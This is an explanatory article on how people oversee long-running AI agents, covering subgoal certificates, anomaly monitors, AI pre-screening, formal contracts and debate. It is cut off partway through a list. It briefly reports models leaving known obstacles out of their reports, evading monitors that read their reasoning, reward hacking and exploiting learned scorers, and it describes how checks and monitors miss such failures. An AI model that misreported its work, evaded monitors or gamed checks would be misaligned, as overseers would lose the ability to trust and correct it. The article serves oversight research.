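# Overseeing long AI agent runs with subgoal checks, anomaly flags and AI pre-screening

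## Why can people not check every step a long-running agent takes?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing an action, such as running a command or calling a tool, and using the result to choose the next one. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent continues until it treats the task as finished or something stops it. People now give agents whole pieces of work, such as changing a large body of code, repeating a published experiment or analysing a dataset. Since an agent can act for hours with nobody watching, the people responsible for the work need a way to find out what it did.

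People checking an agent's run can read its trajectory, the full ordered record of its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Each step in the trajectory is one action, together with the reasoning before it and the result after it. The reasoning is text written by the model, known as its chain of thought. Most long tasks also divide into subgoals, each with its own condition for being finished. A monitor is any program or model that reads a trajectory and scores or flags it. A flag signals that somebody should look at a step, a stretch of steps or the whole run.

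Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent works from eight in the evening until six in the morning and takes 2,000 steps. The job has 20 subgoals, such as copying the customer table, converting the dates, and reconnecting each customer to their past orders. If an engineer spends 30 seconds checking each step, she needs 16.7 hours to review a run that took ten. If the agent does a similar job every night, she falls further behind each day.

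Thirty seconds is also a low estimate, because the output of a single command can fill several screens. The company could split the reading among 17 people and finish in an hour, but then nobody would have read the whole record, which is a problem for long tasks in particular. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where understanding each new problem requires knowing what has already failed. A reader who opens the record at step 1,400 does not know what failed earlier.

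So the engineer needs a monitor, and four numbers help describe how good it is. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 steps are truly bad. The base rate (the share of all cases that are truly bad) is then 1%. If a monitor flags 18 of those 20 steps, its detection rate (the share of truly bad cases that it flags) is 90%. If it also flags 99 of the 1,980 harmless steps, its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags) is 5%. Its precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly bad) is 18 out of 117, or about 15%. The engineer gets more than five false alarms for every real one, despite the high detection rate and low false positive rate, because harmless steps outnumber bad ones 99 to 1.

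### How long agents now work

The best-known figures on long tasks are METR's time horizons, which people often misread as the time an agent can run by itself. They measure difficulty. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and has each AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a human expert time $t$, the model's chance of success is

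$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted for that model. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which $p(t)$ equals one half. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may need far less than eight hours for an eight-hour task. Nor does a horizon of two hours mean a coin toss on every two-hour task. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours: the agent always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

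Estimates of the longest time horizons are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test suite has few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks are more often guessed than measured, and the best models solve nearly all the tasks in the suite. Since May 2026, METR has noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

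METR has since added longer tasks, and published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, using the older suite, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates too, so the work week is only a rough figure. Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally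 hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some critics think the horizons flatter the models badly. The investor and author Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate he gets task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart come out 41 and 33 times higher. METR would not dispute all of this, since it warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and come with clear success criteria. On judgment the models look weaker still: METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered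 none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates. And when Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six current models on its own employees' work, none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The critics' numbers are more worrying for oversight, because an unreliable agent leaves more problems to find in the record of a long run. A company can leave an agent on a job well beyond the length at which it is reliable, and companies do give agents long jobs. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that its model Claude had worked unaided for more than 30 hours, building a workplace chat app. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes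 runs of hours, days or even weeks.

The volume of agent work is also growing. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous AI work as one agent workday, and its agents now put in 5.7 such days per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. The 5.7 workdays come to about 46 hours of agent work per researcher each day. If the agents took steps at the pace of the database example, reading all of it would take each researcher 76 hours a day. Much of the work would be worth reading, since the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. OpenAI cautions that these rates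 also reflect which tasks its staff choose to hand over.

The engineer should read the agent's own report on its night's work, but she cannot rely on it in place of the record. According to the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. Reading only the chain of thought is also unreliable, because in some of OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

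### Approving actions one at a time

The older safeguard checks each action separately. It allows harmless actions, blocks forbidden ones, and asks the user before sensitive ones. OpenAI says many safety controls for AI assistants work this way.

There is a good case for having a person approve each step, because the check comes before the action, which matters a great deal when nobody can undo it. If the agent in the example proposes to delete the old database at step 1,950, a person can refuse and save the company's records, whereas a reviewer who reads about the deletion the next morning is too late to prevent it. The person approving also doesn't need to know about the previous 1,949 steps to see that deleting a database is drastic. For a run of twenty steps with a user at the keyboard, approval may be enough oversight.

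If one in ten steps of a 2,000-step overnight run touches something sensitive, the agent asks for approval 200 times between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., or once every three minutes on average. Somebody has to stay awake to answer, or the agent has to wait until morning. The company can require approval for fewer kinds of actions, but then nobody checks the kinds it exempts. A person who has already clicked through 150 requests may also not read the next 50.

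Even a reviewer who reads every step carefully can miss harm, because steps that each look fine can be harmful together. Suppose that at step 310 the agent copies the customer table into a temporary folder, because working on a copy is faster. At step 900 a script cannot open the folder, so the agent widens the folder's permissions. At step 1,600 it adds the folder to a nightly backup that goes to a shared drive. A sensible engineer might approve each of these steps. Together they let the whole company read every customer's details, which no single request asked her to approve. OpenAI saw this pattern in its own use of a long-running model and paused access to the model after such incidents. According to OpenAI, the difficulty is that the question changes from whether an action is allowed to what outcome the sequence is working toward.

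Other choices never trigger a request because no one thought to list them as sensitive. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records during an analysis, which changes the population the results describe. In the database job, the agent might leave out 3,000 customers who have no postcode because the new database rejects empty fields. That may be the right decision, but the company should make it. The evidence of such a choice is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. Sun and colleagues argue that users remain responsible for the choice even though they now supervise decisions instead of making them.

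Approval still makes sense for the few actions that nobody can reverse. It leaves most of the 2,000 steps unexamined.

### Three ways to stretch an hour of reading

If the engineer has one hour and spends 30 seconds on each step, she can read 120 steps, or 6% of the record. The usefulness of her review therefore depends on which steps she reads.

She can skip reading some of it by checking results instead. Each subgoal has a completion condition, which a program can often test. For example, the new customer table should have as many rows as the old one, and the order totals should match. When a subgoal passes, the system stores a certificate, which records that the subgoal was met and the evidence for it. The row count would catch the 3,000 missing customers at once, but none of these tests would catch the problem with the shared folder, because no subgoal covers it.

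A monitor could help there by comparing each step or stretch of steps with what is normal for runs of this kind and flagging what stands out. A database migration seldom changes who can read a folder, so step 900 might get a high anomaly score. But fifty harmless steps might score at least as high.

The remaining response is pre-screening, in which an AI model reads the steps first and decides what the human reviewer sees and in what form. The model can read all 2,000 steps before the engineer arrives, and it might connect step 310 with steps 900 and 1,600. It could also miss the connection or explain it away.

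Systems can combine these methods, and METR does something similar when it checks its test runs for reward hacks, runs in which a model earned the score without doing the task as intended. One evaluation produces around 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag some of them, METR's staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide the scores.

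For the database job, a pipeline might work like this. As the agent works, a program tests each subgoal and issues certificates for 18, while two fail. A second monitor flags 60 unusual steps. An AI model reads the whole trajectory with the failures and flags marked, sets aside the flags that have an ordinary explanation, and prepares 15 passages of about six steps each, with a note on why each one matters. These passages then go to the engineer. This is called escalation, which means handing a case to a more expensive checker, and eventually to a person. She reads the 15 passages in 45 minutes. She spends the remaining 15 minutes on a random audit, reading 30 steps drawn by chance from the whole record, flagged or not, so that part of her review does not depend on the monitors having been right.

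Most of what she knows about the night now comes from an AI, which can make mistakes and so needs checking. Whatever checks it also needs checking, so adding another AI checker doesn't solve this recursive trust problem.

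## How can a long task be certified one subgoal at a time?

The engineer with the database job would much rather read 20 verdicts, one for each subgoal, than 2,000 steps. But each verdict has to mean something definite, and the 20 together have to mean that the job is done. To achieve this, hierarchical verification arranges the task as a tree, with the whole job at the top and its subgoals below it. Any subgoal too big to test splits into smaller ones.

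Each subgoal has a short contract that lists preconditions, which must hold before the agent starts; a finishing condition, which must hold when it stops; and protected items, which the agent must leave as it found them. A checker, which can be a program, an AI model or a person, tests these terms against evidence such as files, query results and access lists, and ignores the agent's own claim to have finished. If the tests pass, the checker certifies the subgoal.

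Certifying the whole migration does not require counting the customers again. The checker has to decide whether the certificates below, taken together, imply the parent's own goal. If $F_1, \dots, F_n$ are the finishing conditions of the subgoals, it needs

$$F_1 \land F_2 \land \dots \land F_n \Rightarrow F_{\text{parent}}$$

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
CERTIFY(goal):
    if a precondition of goal is false: return FAIL
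    before = record of the protected items
    if goal has subgoals:
        for each subgoal, in order:
            if CERTIFY(subgoal) is FAIL: return FAIL
        if the certificates do not imply goal: return FAIL
    else:
        let the agent work on goal
        if the finishing condition is false: return FAIL
    if the protected items differ from before: return FAIL
    return certificate(goal, evidence)
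```

A FAIL sends the agent back to try again, or escalates the subgoal to a person after a few attempts.

### Two subgoals of the database job

Suppose the old database holds records for 250,000 customers, and the first subgoal is to copy the customer table. Its precondition is that no other program is writing to the old database, and its finishing condition is that every customer number in the old table appears exactly once in the new one. The protected items are the old database and the list of people who can read customer data.

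The agent copies the table and reports success. The checker finds only 247,000 customer numbers, so it doesn't issue a certificate. The missing 3,000 are the customers without postcodes, so the agent changes the postcode field to accept blanks and copies their records. This time the checker finds all 250,000, confirms that the protected items are unchanged, and issues the certificate with the query and its result attached.

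The second subgoal is to reconnect each customer to their past orders. Its precondition is a valid certificate for the customer table, and it finishes when every order in the new database points to exactly one customer. The list of readers stays protected, and the customer table is now protected as well, because merging 40 apparent duplicates while linking orders would make the first certificate out of date. During this subgoal the agent widens the temporary folder's permissions. Every order links correctly, so the finishing condition holds, but the checker finds new names on the list of readers and refuses the certificate. The checker would have missed this if nobody had thought to include that list among the contract's protected items.

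Suppose the agent restores the permissions and gets its second certificate. The parent goal is that every customer and every order is in the new database, correctly linked. The two certificates show that every customer arrived and that every order now in the new database belongs to a customer, but not that every order arrived. The parent check should fail until somebody adds a check that compares the orders in the two databases. Some errors remain even when all the certificates pass, but a reader can find this one just by reading the contracts side by side.

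### Judging work by its parts, 2018 to 2025

The hope that people could supervise work too large for them to judge, by judging parts of it, predates certificates for agent runs, which are recent. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from this stronger model. The experiments used algorithmic puzzles, such as finding shortest paths in a graph, with a program standing in for the person.

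In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed dividing the job of judging an agent's work into smaller parts. A reward model learns from human judgments to score an agent's output. In recursive reward modelling, people use these scores to train simpler agents, which then assist them in judging an agent with a harder task. If that agent writes novels, one assistant might summarise the plot while another checks the grammar. The paper set out a research programme and reported no experiments on recursive reward modelling.

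*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2021) applied decomposition to whole books. It trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote and compared summaries at individual points in this tree and had to read only the text that fed into each point, which made their feedback practical to collect. For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books and rated summaries from one to seven. The best model's summaries got a six roughly 5% of the time and a five roughly 15% of the time, while summaries written by people averaged about six. Most of the model's summaries still weren't good, and many read like lists of events.

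*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each step of the reasoning (process supervision) with feedback on the final answer only (outcome supervision), using grade-school maths. The two led to similar error rates on final answers, and outcome supervision needed far fewer labels. But a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps, and reducing that kind of error required either process supervision or a reward model that had come to imitate it. The best results cut wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and cut flawed reasoning among solutions with right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. The second improvement is more interesting for oversight, because order totals can also match when two mistakes cancel out.

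OpenAI then found a clear advantage for process supervision on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in about 75,000 solutions to competition-style maths problems. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct, and scores a whole solution by the product

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

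A generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each method picked one solution per problem. The reward model trained with process supervision picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the team also ran smaller experiments with matched data, and process supervision also did better in those.

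Later work made step labels easier to produce but less convincing. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) scored each step without human labellers by having a model finish the solution from that point several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. This improved results, but it measures whether the model can still succeed after the step, and a model can sometimes recover from a wrong step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a team at Alibaba found that such labels trained worse step-checkers than labels from people or from a model acting as judge. *ProcessBench* (2024), with 3,400 test cases, showed that existing step-checkers did poorly on problems harder than those they had trained on. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It had found it hard to define a step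 in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was right, and it warned that a model in training learns to exploit a learned scorer.

All of this is easier in mathematics because a wrong step usually stays wrong, but a failed command at step 400 of an agent's run may be a sensible experiment. A subgoal is often easier to judge than a single step because its condition is about the state of the world afterwards.

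### Milestones and verifiers in current agents

A March 2026 framework from Google DeepMind uses subgoals as checkpoints for agents that operate websites. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found that agents most often failed by getting stuck midway, for instance by repeating the same few actions. In their planning method, Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the task's subgoals. As it works, it reviews its screenshots and actions, marks which subgoals it has met, and plans its next move towards one it hasn't. This raised its success rate on the 165 web tasks in WebArena-Lite from 23.0% to 32.1%, or about 15 more tasks.

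Their training method, MiRA, uses subgoals as a source of reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks which subgoals each practice run met, and a second model learns from these marks to estimate progress $P(s)$ in any state $s$. The agent then earns

$$r' = r + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)]$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for finishing the task and $\alpha$ sets how much progress counts. Google's small open model Gemma 3 went from 6.4% to 43.0%, which sounds spectacular. But training on example runs alone took it to 30.9%, and WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, took it to 35.1%. MiRA's advantage over WebRL is therefore about eight points.

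All of these gains are in task success, which doesn't necessarily mean the agents are better supervised. The evidence on checking comes from a separate test of how well the subgoals predicted the outcome. Only 79% of the runs that met every subgoal succeeded. Of the runs that succeeded, only 60% had met every subgoal, because agents sometimes found a valid route that skipped one. The share of subgoals met was more useful as a rough progress score, ranking a successful run above a failed one 84% of the time. That might help a reviewer decide which runs to open first, but it is a weak basis for skipping a run entirely.

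*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer to the tree described above. It gives an agent that operates desktop software a shared record of requirements, each marked pending, verified or invalidated. When the agent judges a subgoal finished, a verifier inspects the screen and can request one read-only check, such as searching a saved file or reading spreadsheet cells. A definite result from that check overrides what the screen seems to show. Without evidence the requirement stays pending, and later evidence can invalidate a verified requirement. In one run the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no such file and kept the subgoal open until the image was on the disk.

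A separate auditor makes the last check. It sees the user's original request, the screenshots and the evidence behind each verdict, but not the planner's reasoning, plan or notes. It is told to try to refute the claim that the task is done. In one task, the agent had to fill in 21 conference cities in a spreadsheet and claimed to have finished after eight. The auditor rejected the claim, and the agent then filled in all 21.

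Hiding the planner's reasoning from the auditor prevents a persuasive but mistaken plan from swaying it. By default, however, the agent, verifier and auditor all run on the same model. If that model misreads the user's request when planning, it may well misread it again when auditing. Hiding the reasoning therefore removes only some of the correlated errors, where checkers tend to be wrong on the same cases.

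Wu and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They also ran rival frameworks with the two smaller models:

| Model | Success alone | With the best rival framework | With StructAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | – | 78.9% |

With StructAgent, the two Qwen models score much higher than they do on their own, but frameworks without its verified record achieve most of the same gain. StructAgent beats the best rival framework by 3.6 points with the smaller model and 2.0 with the larger. Even that margin can't be attributed to the verifiers alone, because StructAgent also adds a memory of past tasks and extra tools.

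The team also tested the verifier by itself on 354 runs, comparing it with a version that saw only screenshots. The full verifier recognised 81% of the truly successful runs, up from 67% with screenshots alone. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of accepted runs that had truly succeeded, rose from 0.70 to 0.76. These figures imply that about 72% of the runs it accepted had really succeeded, which is no better than the screenshot version. The richer evidence made the verifier less likely to reject good work but did not make its approvals more reliable. A certificate needs reliable approvals, because the engineer uses them to decide what she can leave unread. If those runs succeeded about as often as the model did overall, the verifier's approval raised the chance of success from 62% to only 72%.

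In 100 cases where the two verifiers disagreed partway through a task, the one that could check files and application state was right 63 times and the screenshot verifier 31 times, with six unclear. The verifier with file and state access did best where the software leaves something definite to inspect. Page layout and image editing still had to be judged by appearance. The team also audited 83 failed runs and attributed 30% of them mainly to verifier errors. The verifier had accepted weak evidence, missed a condition the agent had met, or failed to detect that a later action had undone earlier work.

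Process supervision has also moved from maths to agents, in reward models that score each action. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) built *Web-Shepherd*, which writes a checklist for a web task and scores each proposed action by how far it advances the list. On the team's own benchmark, it judged actions about 30 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini scored 10.9 points higher when guided by Web-Shepherd than when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Few papers report both the accuracy of the checks and the agent's task success, as this one does. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores how promising the agent's position is and how much the last action improved it. Wang and colleagues object that such learned scores are noisy and that agents in training learn to exploit them, much as DeepSeek found with maths. They prefer explicit milestones, although a model also judges whether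 the agent has met those.

### Contracts and proofs

A certificate covers one run. The checker looked at the new table last night and found every customer in it. A formal proof would cover every run that the plan allows, before the agent starts, which is attractive when one of the steps deletes the old database. An engineer might write the rule

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{delete old database} \Rightarrow \text{copy certified})$$

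where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every point in the run". A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences of actions for one that breaks the rule. If the search covers all of them and finds none, the rule holds for the plan as modelled.

Long plans are hard to certify because they have so many possible action sequences. With ten possible actions at each step, a 30-step plan has $10^{30}$. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) found that current verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. The database job has 2,000 actions and its subgoals average 100 each, so certifying it one subgoal at a time does not by itself bring it within that range.

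Assume-guarantee contracts, which come from the verification of ordinary software, are the standard answer to this problem. Each segment of the plan states what it assumes at the start, $A_i$, and what it guarantees at the end, $G_i$. If a prover can show that every segment delivers its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, it only has to check the joins:

$$\text{start} \Rightarrow A_1, \qquad G_i \Rightarrow A_{i+1}, \qquad G_n \Rightarrow \text{goal}$$

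Splitting 30 steps into three segments of ten reduces the number of sequences to search from $10^{30}$ to $3 \times 10^{10}$. The preconditions and finishing conditions in the verification tree are contracts of this kind, but the checker tests them afterwards.

Dantas and colleagues consider the full version an open problem for agents that plan as they go. A prover needs the segments in advance, but the agent chooses each segment after seeing the results of the last one. A language model can also act differently in the same situation, so it is hard to prove that a segment will always deliver its guarantee. Splitting the database job into 30-step segments would require at least 67 contracts, and nobody could write most of them before the job began.

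Proof works better where the plan is fixed. AgentProof checks agent workflows that developers have laid out in advance, and it handles diagrams of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows in its test, 55% broke a rule about where a person has to approve something. Other systems enforce rules about the order of actions while the agent runs. Agent-C, for example, raised GPT-5's compliance with such rules from 83.7% to 100% and slightly increased its task completion rate, because Agent-C steers the model to a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one.

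An agent can obey the rules without finishing the job, though, so a contract has to test for both. The survey discusses a study of customer-service tasks in which a safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Many of them got stuck trying other unsafe approaches.

The survey's figures are rough. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as very low, mostly because each comes from one or two studies in narrow settings. A single reviewer chose the 38 studies, and a later check found 11 relevant ones that had been missed. The range of 5 to 30 actions describes what researchers have managed so far. Some system outside the survey may do better, but it would have to handle about 70 times as many actions to cover one night of the database job.

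### Who writes the conditions

A proof or certificate is only as reliable as the condition it is based on, and writing conditions takes time and skill. In practice, a model often writes them. In StructAgent, a model writes the conditions as a list of milestones at the start of the task, using the user's request and the first screen. The model keeps a milestone only if losing it would force the agent to redo other work. The auditor is instructed to treat the list as a guess and to follow the user's own words where the two conflict.

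Models are less reliable at this than their fluent output suggests. On a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These are old models, and newer ones may do much better. In a different test, on rules about the order of events, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.1% when the system could ask a person to clear up ambiguities. A wrong condition is worse than a missing one in one respect, because it produces a clean verdict that nobody has a reason to question.

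The risk is greatest when the agent writes the conditions for its own work. In the planning method of Wang and colleagues, one model writes the subgoals, does the work and decides which subgoals it has met. That is fine for planning, but as oversight it is close to letting a student set and mark their own exam. The database agent might write that the copy is finished when "the new table exists and contains customers", and an incomplete copy with 247,000 customers would pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If the agent mistakes customers without postcodes for junk, it will leave them out of both the copy and the condition, and the certificate will be accurate but won't reveal that they are missing.

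Training can make this worse, because an agent rewarded for meeting subgoals it chooses itself has an incentive to choose easy ones. MiRA limits this incentive by having a different model write the subgoals and by keeping a separate estimate of success, trained only on whether the whole task succeeded.

The engineer can do something similar by fixing the conditions before the agent starts and not letting it edit them. She could have a different model draft them, then approve the drafts herself. Twenty contracts at two minutes each take 40 minutes, and if the agent does a similar job every night, she can reuse most of them. She can also test a contract first by deleting 100 customers from a practice copy and seeing whether the check fails. It is harder to test whether the list of protected items is complete, because she can only try the kinds of damage she has thought of.

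## When do correct parts fail to add up to a correct whole?

Suppose the engineer finds 20 certificates for the database job, one for every subgoal. The migration can still have gone wrong in four ways: a checker may have passed bad work, the company may need something that no subgoal covered, the agent may have damaged something outside the job, or it may have taken several steps that are harmful only in combination. Stricter checks on each subgoal would catch more of the bad work, but they would do very little about the other three problems.

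### Errors that survive the checks

One subgoal is to convert the dates, and it is finished when every date in the new database is valid. The agent reads some of the old dates in the American order, so 3 April becomes 4 March. Since 4 March is a valid date, the checker issues the certificate.

A slip like this may be rare for any one subgoal, but the job gives it 20 chances. Suppose each subgoal has a 5% chance of containing a flaw. A run then has no flaws with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so 64% of unchecked runs contain at least one. Now add a checker that catches 90% of flaws and raises no false alarms. A subgoal passes if it is sound, which happens 95% of the time, or if it is flawed and the checker misses the flaw, which happens 0.5% of the time. The chance that a run with all 20 certificates contains a flaw is therefore

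$$1 - \left(\frac{0.95}{0.955}\right)^{20} \approx 0.10$$

About 10% of fully certified runs are still flawed. If the company does a similar job every night, it gets about three such runs a month. Splitting the work more finely doesn't change much, because 100 subgoals with a 1% flaw rate each give almost the same percentage. A better checker that catches 99% of flaws lowers it to about 1%.

Only about 40% of runs would earn all 20 certificates on the first attempt. In the rest, the agent has to redo at least one step. The 10% figure still holds if every attempt has the same odds, but it gets worse if the agent responds to a failed check by fixing only what the check measures and leaving the underlying flaw.

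All this assumes that flaws in different subgoals are independent, as are the checker's misses. Flaws tend to cluster, because an agent that misunderstands the job gets several subgoals wrong. This helps, since the checker would have to miss every one of them for the run to pass. But misses also cluster. Suppose the checker catches every flaw on nine nights out of ten and none on the tenth, perhaps because somebody pointed it at an old test copy. It still catches 90% of flaws on average, but the flawed share of runs that pass at the first attempt rises from 10% to 15%. If the checker shares the agent's misunderstanding, it won't catch the resulting flaw, however many subgoals it checks.

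### Harm that no certificate mentions

The missing orders were easy to spot on paper because the parent goal mentioned orders. Suppose the old customer table also has a column marking people who have refused marketing emails. The contract only compares customer numbers, so this column can arrive blank, and the parent goal doesn't mention marketing. If it does arrive blank, every certificate is still accurate and together they imply the parent goal as written, but the next newsletter goes to everyone, including the people who refused.

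The agent can also break things unrelated to the new database. Before copying the customer table, it has to make sure no other program is writing to it, so it stops the program that sends out invoices and never restarts it. The new database is correct, but the company stops billing its customers. Nobody had thought to list invoicing among the contract's protected items. The engineer could instead record the whole system before and after the run, including files, permissions and running programs, and ask the agent to explain each difference. That would catch the stopped program, but somebody would also have to sort through thousands of legitimate differences.

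Harmful combinations are even harder to detect. To test the links between customers and orders, the agent saves a file of names and customer numbers in a shared folder. Later it saves a file of purchases by customer number in the same folder for the finance team. Neither file shows what a named person bought, so each might pass a privacy check, but anyone who opens both can work it out. A checker could look at pairs of steps, but 2,000 steps make about two million pairs. The exposed customer table in the earlier example took three steps (310, 900 and 1,600), and there are about 1.3 billion sets of three.

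Researchers know a version of this problem well. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) mentions an agent that calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups and then analyses the most surprising one. Every calculation can be correct, but with 200 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will look statistically significant even if there are no real effects.

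### Flaws that nobody can find

Nobody can check every combination, so it makes sense to have a model look for problems. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one model defends a piece of work, another attacks it, and a person judges. The defender breaks its case into smaller claims, the attacker picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. In the database job, the attacker might dispute the date conversion, then one year's dates, then a single order from 3 April, which the judge can look up.

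*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate in which people argued over physics problems that the judges found hard. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make only correct claims that together implied something false. The team then let the honest debater dispute whether the claims supported the answer, which is what the parent check does for certificates.

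Researchers studying debate had no fix for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater can defend a false answer with an argument made of a great many plausible pieces, only one or a few of which are wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which piece to attack, and the dishonest debater may not know which piece is wrong either.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number has factors without finding any of them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number has no factors and splits the claim into 1,000 pieces, each stating that there are no factors in a certain range. The honest debater knows that at least one piece is false, but she would have to find a factor to say which one, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for large enough numbers.

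If exactly one of 1,000 pieces is false and the judge checks 20 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it. She would have to check 500 for an even chance. If 50 pieces were false, the same 20 checks would find at least one almost two thirds of the time. Sampling is therefore quite good at finding widespread errors but very bad at finding a single fatal one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is hard, so failing to name the false piece means little. The physics problems worried them more. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and it would be indistinguishable from an honest one. Honest arguments were also long and depended on nearly every piece. One had around 30 pieces with less than half of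 it laid out, and the debaters' largest disagreement over any final piece was between 96% and roughly 100%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which is difficult for someone who isn't a physicist.

These worked examples come from a small team looking for weaknesses, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could spot the flaws. Still, their conclusion is hard to reject. People can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for flaws, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, says debate would need a solution to obfuscated arguments, among other things, before anyone could rely on it to align very powerful AI.

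### Changing the rules of debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, get around the problem by making the defender write everything down. The name refers to limits on both sides: the honest debater needs little more effort than solving the problem takes, and the judge needs far less. A debate goes as follows:

1. The defender writes out its whole chain of reasoning, in steps that a person could check.
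2. The attacker reads all of it and names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, and its correctness decides the debate.

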